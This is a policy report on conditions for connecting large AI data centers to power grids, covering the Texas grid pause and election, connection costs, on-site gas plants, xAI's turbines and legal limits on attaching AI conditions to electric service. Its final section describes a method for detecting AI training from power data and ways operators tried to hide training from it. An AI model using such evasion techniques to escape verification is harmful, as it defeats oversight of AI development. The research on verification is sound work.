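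The timing suggests that the election influenced Abbott. In November 2025 he had welcomed a $40 billion investment by Google and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". A Fox News poll published shortly before the August directive put him only one percentage point ahead of Hinojosa, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, though other polls gave him a larger lead. In a University of Texas survey that August, 57% of voters opposed building a data center in their community and 30% supported it.

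Abbott's campaign spokesman, Eduardo Leal, replied in The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor's Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate* that the governor's "top priority is to protect Texans' safety and quality of life". Leal also pointed to Abbott's instructions to regulators on water. The record gives this some support, since Abbott issued his directive on costs in June, before Hinojosa called for a moratorium in July, and ERCOT had its own reasons to check an enormous queue.

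The motives are hard to separate, and both may be real. The checks on land and project readiness would have been useful in any year. The campaign more easily explains the decision to stop everything in August and ask about noise and traffic, especially since ERCOT would not finish until after the vote.

### Environmental permits and grid approvals

In September, Abbott added a second restriction. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, to stop issuing permits for data centers until they paid their own way, protected the grid and water supplies, and completed two audits, one by ERCOT and one by the Texas Water Development Board, the state's water planning agency.

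This could affect some projects that the grid pause did not cover. A data center that generates its own electricity does not need ERCOT's approval to take power from the grid, but its gas turbines generally need an air permit. Together, the two restrictions made it harder to avoid the audit by going off-grid.

TCEQ had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). This did not restart grid approvals, so a developer could get an air permit for its backup generators and still lack ERCOT's permission to draw 100 MW. The halt on air permits was temporary, according to *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026), so the resumed reviews do not show that ERCOT had finished its audit.

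### The election and the 2027 session

Hinojosa defeated Abbott on November 3 with 56% of the vote in the election-night count (Radcliffe, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, 2026). She is the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990 (AP, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset*, 2026). She takes office in January 2027, the month the legislature meets.

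Hinojosa had promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers passed protections for residents. Abbott's pause gave developers an end point to work toward, since each could answer ERCOT's questions and wait for the report. Hinojosa's moratorium would end only when the legislature acted, which no developer can control.

Her proposals would also replace many of Abbott's questions with standards. Companies would have to prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water, including through hidden costs. This could be very difficult to prove for a large data center, because of its effect on wholesale prices. She also wants companies to hire skilled union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. Those conditions are closer to Singapore's requirements on jobs and training than to anything in SB 6.

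The scope of the moratorium is uncertain. Hinojosa told a television station that it would apply to "any new permits", but a grid connection also depends on studies and a contract with a utility. To stop connections, she would probably need the PUCT and ERCOT to cooperate, as Abbott did. She can influence the PUCT by appointing commissioners as terms end. *Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) reports that the state's incoming leaders can also appoint new environmental regulators.

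The audit could help Hinojosa even if she considered it political theater. ERCOT's final report would give lawmakers information about subsidies, water and ownership as they decide which disclosures should lead to legal limits. Her aims partly overlap with those of Abbott, who had also planned to seek laws on water-efficient cooling and tax exemptions, though Hinojosa wants to end every subsidy.

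Kearney and Crooks report that the pause raised doubts about whether developers would recover hundreds of millions of dollars in grid deposits. SB 6 entitles a developer that withdraws to at least a partial refund, but the developer also gives up its place in the process.

ERCOT's Batch Zero results are due on April 9, during a regular session of the Texas legislature that can last 140 days, from mid-January to about the end of May. If Hinojosa's moratorium covers grid connections and lawmakers take most of the session, a developer could learn how much power its site can have and still be unable to connect.

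## What the terms cost data centers and how they can avoid them

A developer has reason to accept a utility's terms as long as they cost less than the developer's next-best source of power. That might be an on-site gas plant or a grid connection in another state, and its cost depends mostly on how soon it can deliver electricity. For a 1 GW data center, ten times the size of the project in earlier sections, a one-year delay costs about seven times as much as all the minimum charges in a 12-year AEP Ohio contract.

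### The terms compared with construction and delay

A data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A site with a 1 GW grid contract would cost somewhat less, because cooling uses some of that power. Other estimates depend on the generation of chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The server maker Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

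Estimates of revenue vary more. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas, June 2026), a report from the market intelligence firm Cleanview, puts it at $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. That matches a five-year contract in which Microsoft pays the cloud company Nebius $11.6 million a year per megawatt, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates nearly $200 million a month for a 100 MW site, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt. It assumes that the operator sells computing time by the hour at current prices and keeps its chips busy 70% of the time.

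A delay postpones most of this revenue and many of the costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore modeled the value of a 100 MW American data center over 12 years, plus what the business would be worth at the end. A one-year delay reduced that value by $543 million, or about 5.5%. Ten such sites would lose $5.4 billion, the figure this report uses for 1 GW.

AEP Ohio's tariff is a good test because its terms are strict and public. With a four-year ramp-up and eight further years, the minimum demand charges on a 1,000 MW contract are:

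**(425,000 + 552,500 + 680,000 + 765,000 + 8 × 850,000) kW × $6.74 × 12 months ≈ $746 million**

Fixed charges bring the total to $750 million. The collateral is half of that and falls to zero after seven years of prompt payment. The table assumes that tying up the collateral costs the developer 10% a year. The table also includes the $50,000 per MW that Texas developers had to commit for Batch Zero, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

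| Item for a 1 GW site | Amount | Share of $44 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Texas financial commitment | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Cost of financing AEP Ohio's collateral | $158 million | 0.4% |
| AEP Ohio's collateral | $375 million | 0.9% |
| AEP Ohio's minimum charges over 12 years | $750 million | 1.7% |
| Value lost in a one-year delay | $5.4 billion | 12% |
| Revenue postponed by a one-year delay | $11 billion to $24 billion | 25% to 55% |

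Paying AEP Ohio's minimum charges for 12 years on an empty building would cost a developer as much as a seven-week delay. A data center that runs at full capacity would owe the transmission charges anyway, so its main extra cost is financing the collateral, which is about as expensive as an 11-day delay.

Collateral is a heavier burden for a startup, which would have to find $375 million before it earned anything, than for a technology giant that is exempt. The Texas commitment is small for both. Jessie Horn, a lawyer for the PUCT, described it as an incentive to request the right amount of capacity. It probably works best on speculators without financing.

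Disclosure costs even less, but companies still avoid it when nothing depends on their answers. Inside Climate News reported that only 28 companies had responded by late summer to the Texas survey of water and power use that preceded the governor's audit.

### How much more a utility could charge

These figures suggest that utilities could charge far more before developers left. The limit depends on the alternative:

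**largest extra charge ≈ value of the time the grid saves + extra cost of the alternative**

The most common alternative is an on-site gas plant. In Prabhakar's brief on the Ohio tariff, electricity from small on-site turbines costs $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour, with a midpoint of about $90. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put grid power at $75. A 1 GW site running constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so generating its own power would cost $131 million more a year, or about $1.6 billion over 12 years.

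| When the grid can deliver | Value of time saved | Extra cost of on-site power | Most the utility could charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before an on-site plant | $5.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
| At the same time | $0 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| One year after an on-site plant | −$5.4 billion | $1.6 billion | Nothing |

In the last row, the developer would build its own plant even if the utility dropped every condition. This is true at the top of Prabhakar's range, where 12 years of on-site power would cost $3.9 billion more than grid power. The amounts are rough because the model discounts future money, while the power costs here are undiscounted. But they explain how the same minimum bill can be easy to impose in one place and useless in another.

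Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that American developers typically need one to two years to procure on-site power and can start operating a year or more sooner than with a grid connection. A utility that wants to attach demanding conditions therefore needs to offer a faster connection in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also advise governments to create fast-track reviews for projects that meet public goals, and argue that a government has wide freedom to bargain if it can really shorten the wait.

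A developer can also start with its own turbines and connect to the grid later. By then the utility can no longer offer an earlier opening. In this example it can still offer a saving of $131 million a year, so it keeps some bargaining power, though much less.

### What BloombergNEF counted in Texas

Patel reported that BloombergNEF estimated in August 2026 that the Texas audit would delay 49.8 GW of data centers, about 20% of the US pipeline, and cost up to $15 billion. The dollar figure does not mean that all of this capacity would otherwise have opened soon. More than 70% of the roughly 50 GW that BloombergNEF tracks in Texas was at an early stage, and it expected only about 8.25 GW of new data centers on the ERCOT grid through 2030.

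Utility Dive describes the method behind a lower figure of $8 billion. BloombergNEF forecast that 1.2 GW would open between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, assumed that 60% of the delayed capacity was for AI, and valued AI computing at $1.76 billion per gigawatt a month:

**1.2 GW × 60% × $1.76 billion ≈ $1.27 billion a month**

At that rate, $8 billion is a little over six months of revenue. If all the delayed capacity were for AI, the same calculation would give about $13.3 billion, so the $15 billion estimate is probably also based on a longer delay or more capacity.

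Both figures measure revenue, so they overstate the loss to companies that open later and still earn most of it. The pause also delayed some projects by less than its full length. ERCOT said in August that the first group would not move forward until mid-December, more than four months after the governor's order, but it had not asked to postpone the study results due in April 2027. A developer waiting for those results may have lost little time, while one ready to take power in September could have lost the full four months.

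### The cost of brief cuts

Agreeing to curtailment costs a data center less than a long wait for connection if the cuts are rare. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimated how much new demand the existing US power system could serve if that demand could be curtailed. They added a constant new load to hourly demand in 22 large grid regions and cut the new load whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak.

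If the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, the regions could serve another 76 GW. At 0.5% they could serve 98 GW, and at 1% they could serve 126 GW. In the 0.25% case, cuts occurred in about 85 hours a year and lasted 1.7 hours on average, and in most of those hours the customers lost only part of their supply. BloombergNEF forecasts 106 GW of new US demand driven by data centers by 2035, according to Bloomberg's *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026). The 0.25% cut would in principle make room for about 70% of that demand.

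For a 1 GW site, a loss of 0.25% of annual revenue would be $28 million to $60 million, and a loss of 1% would be $110 million to $240 million. This assumes that revenue falls in proportion to electricity use and that the computers restart without trouble. Even a 1% loss would be worth accepting if it got the site connected several months earlier.

The Duke estimate is in some ways an upper limit. It does not account for whether transmission lines could carry the power to each site, and data centers cluster in places where the lines are often the main constraint. The 76 GW is spread over the whole country, so spare capacity in one region is little help to a developer in Dallas or Dublin, Ohio. A utility would still have to run local studies before relying on the estimate.

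How a data center cuts its demand matters as much as how often it does so. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested software from the startup Emerald AI on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in Phoenix, Arizona. Users labeled how much delay was acceptable for each job. When the local utility faced high demand, the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and left the urgent ones running. The cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours and still met its agreed performance targets.

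The demonstration is useful, but the cluster drew well under 1 MW, less than a thousandth of the demand of a 1 GW site. The mix of jobs also matters because, as Thomas notes, an operator can save a training run and resume it later, whereas customers lose access when a model answering their requests goes offline. A 25% reduction would also fall far short of the complete shutdown that Texas can require of data centers beside existing power plants. Nvidia and its partners planned a much larger test at a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, in 2026, but its results were unconfirmed in early December.

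A harsh penalty for failing to cut demand can cost a data center more than the cuts would. Under the terms PJM proposed in November, a data center that missed one instruction to reduce its demand would lose its interruptible service for 120 days. A 1 GW site without its own generation would lose at least $3.6 billion in revenue, about 130 times the lowest annual cost of the cuts in Duke's 0.25% case. Developers who accept interruptible service therefore have a strong reason to install batteries or generators, which also make it easier to do without the grid.

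### Gas plants at the data center

Plans for on-site power have grown quickly. By February 2026, Cleanview had identified 46 US data centers that planned to generate their own electricity, with 56 GW of capacity, roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity, according to Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026). By June, the count was 59 sites and about 90 GW, more than 25% of the total. By October, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants with over 115 GW of capacity, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

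BloombergNEF's count is higher. By November, it had found 165 GW of gas plants proposed alongside US data centers, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), which adds that the total is not a forecast of what companies will build.

Much less capacity is operating. In June, Thomas counted about 2 GW in operation and 1.1 GW under construction, while 60% of the planned capacity was only announced or in early planning. Newsroom America later gave Cleanview's figures as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Part of that rise may come from a change in counting, because Thomas (2026) wrote in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that construction had only roughly quadrupled since June. Even on the higher figures, about 18% of the announced capacity was operating or under construction.

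Equipment is one reason for the gap. Utilities prefer large combined-cycle turbines, which use gas most efficiently, but some buyers must wait until the early 2030s for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that turbines of about 50 MW or more take at least two to three years to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Developers have turned to smaller turbines, ship and truck engines, fuel cells and rebuilt Boeing 747 engines.

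For data centers that generate their own power, the price of turbines matters less than how soon they can start running. In December 2025 the developer Crusoe agreed to buy 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. The order was for 1.21 GW at $1.25 billion, or about $1 million per megawatt, with deliveries starting in 2027. At that price, turbines for a 1 GW site would cost just over 2% of its construction budget, excluding installation, spare units and gas supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that doubling the cost of turbines would reduce the value of a 100 MW data center with on-site power by $168 million, slightly less than a three-month delay would.

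On-site plants have other drawbacks. A data center that relies on them needs spare units for breakdowns, and it often needs batteries because AI training can change power use faster than an engine can respond. Most on-site plants also burn more gas per unit of electricity than a modern utility plant. If developers built and ran every announced plant, US power sector emissions would rise by 10% of their 2025 level, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

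Ohio offers some evidence that grid terms push developers to generate their own power. Meta and the data center company EdgeConneX are building 736 MW of gas plants in New Albany, in the area where AEP Ohio stopped signing up data centers for 28 months. Thomas attributes the trend partly to that halt and partly to the tariff that followed. The halt is the more plausible cause, because a year's delay costs much more than the tariff's charges.

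BloombergNEF treats the drop in requests to AEP Ohio as relatively strong evidence that financial commitments work, but finds that most policies to speed up connections are too new to judge.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's xAI was the first to show how much time on-site power could save. In June 2024 it began installing mobile gas generators at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and by early September it was running its first group of chips. The whole project took about four months. Thomas estimates that the same data center in Virginia, with an ordinary grid connection, would have opened in 2031.

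xAI then built a larger plant for its second data center in Southaven, Mississippi, a few miles away across the state line. It started 18 temporary turbines there in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year. By mid-2026, Cleanview counted 1,498 MW of gas turbines across the two sites, about three-quarters of all the on-site data center power then operating in the country.

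The legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer is really mobile if it powers a permanent building:

- **March 10, 2026:** Mississippi's environmental regulator gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines, three weeks after a contentious public hearing. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, notes that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week earlier.
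- **April 9:** Civil rights and community groups appealed the permit. They argued that it relied on faulty data about pollution, according to their lawyers' account, Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.
- **April 14:** The NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued xAI in federal court over 27 turbines that it said had run without permits. It later asked for an order to stop them.
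- **October:** The judge refused a request from the Trump administration to end the case, then rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss it.

In the second ruling, Judge Debra Brown held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She did not decide whether xAI had broken the Clean Air Act, but her ruling weakens, at least in that court, the argument that a developer can avoid a permit by keeping its turbines on wheels.

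The fines alone might not have deterred xAI. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A year of violations would cost $45 million if the court counted one a day, or $1.2 billion if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. Both amounts are well below the $5.4 billion that a 1 GW data center loses in a one-year delay, so a developer could rationally build first and pay the fines later.

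An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, because the data center would lose computing power as well as money. Bot Mutiny reported that xAI, while trying to pause the case, told an appeals court that the US military relied on its Grok model for targeting. The risk of a shutdown may explain why xAI made that argument. As of early December, there was no confirmed outcome to the NAACP's request for such an order. The NAACP also argues in its complaint that a plant this large must use the best available pollution controls for as long as it runs, so a full permit could be costly too.

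### Off-grid sites and the laws that help them

A data center with no grid connection avoids the utility's minimum bill, collateral requirement and connection queue. It also avoids Texas's curtailment duty, because it draws no grid power for ERCOT to cut. ERCOT says in a news release on Batch Zero (ERCOT, 2026) that truly isolated sites generally fall outside its connection process but may still have to register with the PUCT.

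Two of the largest off-grid plans are Joule Capital Partners' Utah campus, which plans to generate 12 GW by 2032, and the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which has ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines. Neither plan has a precedent at its scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that on-site power suits sites of a few hundred megawatts but becomes much harder at several gigawatts, because contractors lack experience and failures are harder to manage.

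Some states have made this route easier:

- **Ohio** passed House Bill 15 in 2025, which created a 45-day approval process for on-site generation. Thomas reports that it requires no public notice, hearing or consultation with local officials.
- **New Mexico** let the operators of small private grids bypass the state's renewable energy requirements.
- **Wyoming** normally reviews large industrial projects for 18 months, but some developers avoid the review by building in existing industrial parks.

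In Ohio, a developer can therefore choose between a 12-year contract with AEP Ohio and a 45-day approval for its own plant. The state's utility commission imposed strict terms on the contract in the same year that the legislature removed public scrutiny from the approval process. The option to build a plant weakens the tariff as leverage, although the developer also needs equipment and fuel, which take much longer than 45 days to arrange.

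Many off-grid projects are meant to be temporary. Meta's data center in El Paso will run on 813 small gas generators for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably ask to connect them to its grid. Meta's off-grid plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and the company has promised to pay for new grid equipment there. Meta may eventually need a utility's agreement at both sites, but it will negotiate while they are already earning money.

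### Moving to another state or country

A developer can also leave for a place with easier terms. Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Mexico and Wyoming account for 83% of planned on-site capacity, and most of them offer nearby gas, quick approvals or both.

The minimum bill is unlikely to make many data centers locate elsewhere. For a 100 MW data center, AEP Ohio's charges over 12 years come to less than 1% of the site's estimated value of $10 billion, even if it never uses any power. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million, or more than 3% of that value, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A six-month delay would cost about as much, so the proposals in Texas to repeal tax exemptions may matter more to developers than stricter grid terms would.

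A developer loses least by moving before it has bought land and started its grid connection studies. If it moves later, it gives up its place in one queue and starts at the back of another, unless it has already filed a duplicate request there.

Developers may also have fewer states they can easily move to, which would reduce what they gain by leaving. In July 2026, a few weeks before the Texas pause, New York halted approvals of new data centers for up to a year, Utility Dive reported.

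Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what the same 100 MW data center would be worth in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first, about 3.5% ahead of the second-place United States. An approved project took about 22 months to start operating in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

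The model is more useful for showing the effect of delay than for predicting where companies will go. It ranks the UAE first, yet the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. The basic ranking also leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran. When the study added a long conflict, with higher insurance costs and a one-year delay, the UAE fell to sixth.

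### Permits, pipelines and backup

None of these exits is free of government control, but each one changes which officials have it.

| Exit | What the developer avoids | Who can still delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas, grid connection later | The wait for first power | Air and pipeline regulators, then the utility |
| Permanently off-grid | Utility tariffs and grid curtailment | Air and pipeline regulators, local authorities |
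| Another state | One state's terms | The new state's regulators and utility |
| Another country | American utility rules | The host government and its grid operator |

Air permits have delayed large projects. Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW gas plant in Vineland, New Jersey. Its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft requires it to deliver computing capacity in nine stages, seven of which depend on that plant. For about two months in the fall of 2026, Texas's halt on environmental permits delayed even projects that did not need the state's grid.

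Officials can also use fuel supply as leverage. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW site that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use. In April, Oracle and its partner replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. This addressed some local objections to pollution, but most fuel cells of this kind still run on natural gas. Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

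These delays make total on-site power hard to predict. Thomas estimates that between 5 and 13 GW could be operating by the end of 2027, depending largely on permits and construction. At the low end, a limited number of companies could still avoid the grid connection terms by generating power on-site, but most others would need a utility.

An air regulator has narrower leverage than a utility commission because its permits concern pollution. It can require cleaner equipment or refuse to permit a plant that would make the local air unsafe, but it has no obvious reason to demand a minimum bill or protect households from higher electricity rates. A developer that wants the grid as backup still has to accept the utility's terms.

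## Could a power connection carry conditions on AI development?

AEP Ohio's tariff, Senate Bill 6 and the FERC orders govern how data centers pay for power and when they must give it up. None of them concerns how a company develops or tests AI models. A legislature could attach conditions on AI development to electric service, and a developer that needed 1 GW quickly would have reason to accept them. But few people have proposed this, and utility regulators have little power to do it on their own.

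### Proposals on land, construction and grid security

The US government came closest when it planned to act as a landlord. On January 14, 2025, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land for "frontier" AI data centers, which could develop models about as capable as the best of their time. Companies would compete for the sites, much as they do for capacity in Singapore. The leases would include several terms on AI:

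- The company would follow security standards for the site and for model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.
- It would agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models at the site for national security and other significant risks.
- It would report its investors, and the departments could limit the involvement of anyone they considered a security risk.
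- It would give the government access to the models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates.

Applicants also had to describe the AI training they planned to do at the site, which the Texas audit did not require. Companies had to cooperate with the institute, but the order did not require their models to pass the evaluations, and it named no result that would end the lease. A company that disliked the terms could also build on private land.

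President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025). The departments had been due to announce the winners about three weeks earlier, and no company is known to have signed a lease on the original terms. Its replacement, *EO 14318*, directed the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

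Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much broader condition in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, and also protect workers, electricity customers and the environment. The bill would pressure Congress as much as AI companies, because no company could end the halt by testing its own models more carefully.

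The bill counts a site as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models at scale, or if it exceeds 20 MW and can either deliver 20 kW to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. An inspector could check the racks and cooling pipes without knowing what software the site ran, but a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would also qualify. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Its quarterly reports would have to cover water, noise, wages and energy use, but not which models a site trained.

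Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both bills would regulate construction, so they would cover off-grid sites.

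The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed in *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* that FERC give large loads a faster connection if they accepted curtailment and adopted binding security controls on their "grid-facing systems". This would use the wait for power as leverage, but a company could meet the conditions without testing any AI models. In June 2026, FERC told grid operators to address five issues, which did not include computer security.

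The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has proposed that large "computational load entities" register with it and follow its standards, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. The article reports that the Data Center Coalition responded, "Do not single out one industry". The industry would probably object more strongly to rules on AI models than to reliability rules.

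State proposals on data centers have mostly concerned matters other than AI development. By March 2026, 12 states were considering statewide limits on data center construction and more than 100 local communities had adopted a moratorium, according to the newsletter Wyde (2026). Abreu, who reviewed state policies across the country, describes rules on grid reliability, cost-sharing and co-location, and tax incentives that depend on benefits to host communities. No state bill of 2026 is known to make electric service depend on how a company develops or tests AI.

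### NAACP v. Federal Power Commission

A utility commission has only the powers that a statute gives it. Ohio's commission could approve a minimum bill because state law requires it to regulate rates and terms of service. It could not regulate AI models merely because its members thought the models were dangerous.

The leading federal case on this limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. FPC* (1976). In 1972 the NAACP and other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to require equal employment opportunity at the companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required the companies to adopt affirmative action programs and allowed workers to file complaints with the commission. The commission refused, saying that its statutes concerned the economic regulation of energy companies and gave it no power over their hiring.

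The groups argued that the power and gas laws repeatedly mention the "public interest", and that ending discrimination is in the public interest. The Court rejected this argument without a dissent. It held that the phrase "is not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and takes its meaning from the purpose of each law. The main purpose of these laws was plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices. The Court wrote that Congress clearly could have told the commission to fight discrimination, but had not.

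The Court left an exception for effects on rates. If a utility discriminates against a worker and a court awards back pay, the utility pays twice for the same work. The commission should keep that extra cost out of customers' bills, but only once a court or agency has quantified it. Justice Lewis Powell added that some costs, such as the lower efficiency of demoralized workers, were too speculative to count.

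The case was about utilities' own conduct, whereas a condition on AI would apply to what a utility's customer does. If an AI company is fined for releasing a dangerous model, the fine is not included in anyone's electricity rates. The company's conduct could affect rates only indirectly, for example if a government closed its data center and left the utility with stranded costs.

Suppose a utility spends $90 million on upgrades for a 100 MW data center, and a federal agency later orders its only tenant to stop training models there. A commission could reasonably ask for more collateral, because the site might soon stop paying. That risk would not give the commission a reason to tell the tenant how to test its models. Without a federal order, the commission would have to guess how much unsafe AI development raised the chance of closure. A guess of three percentage points would add $2.7 million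 to the expected loss, but that figure would have the same weakness as the costs Powell rejected.

In its ruling, the Court noted that the commission could consider conservation, environmental and antitrust questions as well as financial ones. Three years earlier, in *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC*, the U.S. Supreme Court had held that the commission must generally consider competition when a utility issues securities. But the Court found support for that duty in the Federal Power Act. A condition on grid-facing computers also fits the law's purpose, because a hacked data center could disrupt other people's power supply.

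It would be hard to justify refusing power to a data center on the grounds that its AI model could hack power systems. Supporters of a wider rule might argue that such a model is itself a threat to reliability. That would be a real concern, but the same model could attack the grid from anywhere, including a site in another state.

*NAACP* interprets federal law, so it limits FERC more directly than state commissions. A state legislature could require its commission to consider AI safety. Without such a law, a utility would also have to explain why it treated two customers differently. If two 100 MW data centers have the same load pattern and collateral but only one has an independent audit of its models, the utility has no obvious difference in cost or risk to cite.

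### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress might prevent states from passing such a law. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

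Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger federal role by September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of early December, neither draft was known to have become law.

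A minimum bill for all large data centers would probably survive the House draft because it does not target AI development. A state law that withheld power until a company passed an audit of its AI models probably would not, even if the state put it in its utility code. Whether a state could require a site to disclose its tenants is less clear and might depend on why the state wanted the names.

### What the electricity supplier knows

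Even a lawful condition would be of little use if nobody could check compliance. Before a data center opens, its electricity supplier learns a lot about its power needs, but usually much less about the computing inside.

| Information | What the supplier usually knows |
|---|---|
| Location and maximum demand | Both, from the application and contract |
| Load pattern | Electricity use over time, from the meter |
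| Owner | The company that signs the contract, and its parent if the terms require disclosure |
| Main tenant | Often nothing, unless the tenant signs or guarantees the contract |
| AI model and its purpose | Nothing, unless someone reports it |

NERC's draft standards cover data for connection studies, operational data and communications, and the monitoring of electrical disturbances, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), a data center advisory group. The added information would help grid engineers predict how a site might behave during a fault, but it would not show which company's model was running there.

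### Whether power data can reveal training

Training a large model makes a data center's power use rise and fall in a fairly regular rhythm. Thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange their results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use drops by about 30% during each exchange. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 model caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inference, in which a finished model answers requests, usually has no single rhythm because requests start and end at different times.

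A meter that records average use every 15 minutes cannot capture this cycle, because each reading covers about 900 repetitions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a faster meter at the edge of a site could reveal. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the site's power use for five minutes and divide the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
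2. In each piece, measure the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Find the strongest path through the pieces, with a penalty for each change of frequency, since a real training cycle speeds up and slows down gradually.
4. Report training if the path's score is higher than 99% of the scores from sites running mainly inference.

The score is:

**score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for frequency changes) ÷ number of pieces**

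In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

At a 1% false alarm rate per five-minute recording, a site that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. The researchers reduced the chance of wrongly accusing a site to about 0.1% by combining a whole day's recordings.

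They also tested eight ways to hide training, such as adding random pauses or mixing in other work. Most failed. The best varied how much work the chips did in each cycle, which hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of these runs. In a small experiment, hiding training this way also took 93% more computation to produce an equally good model.

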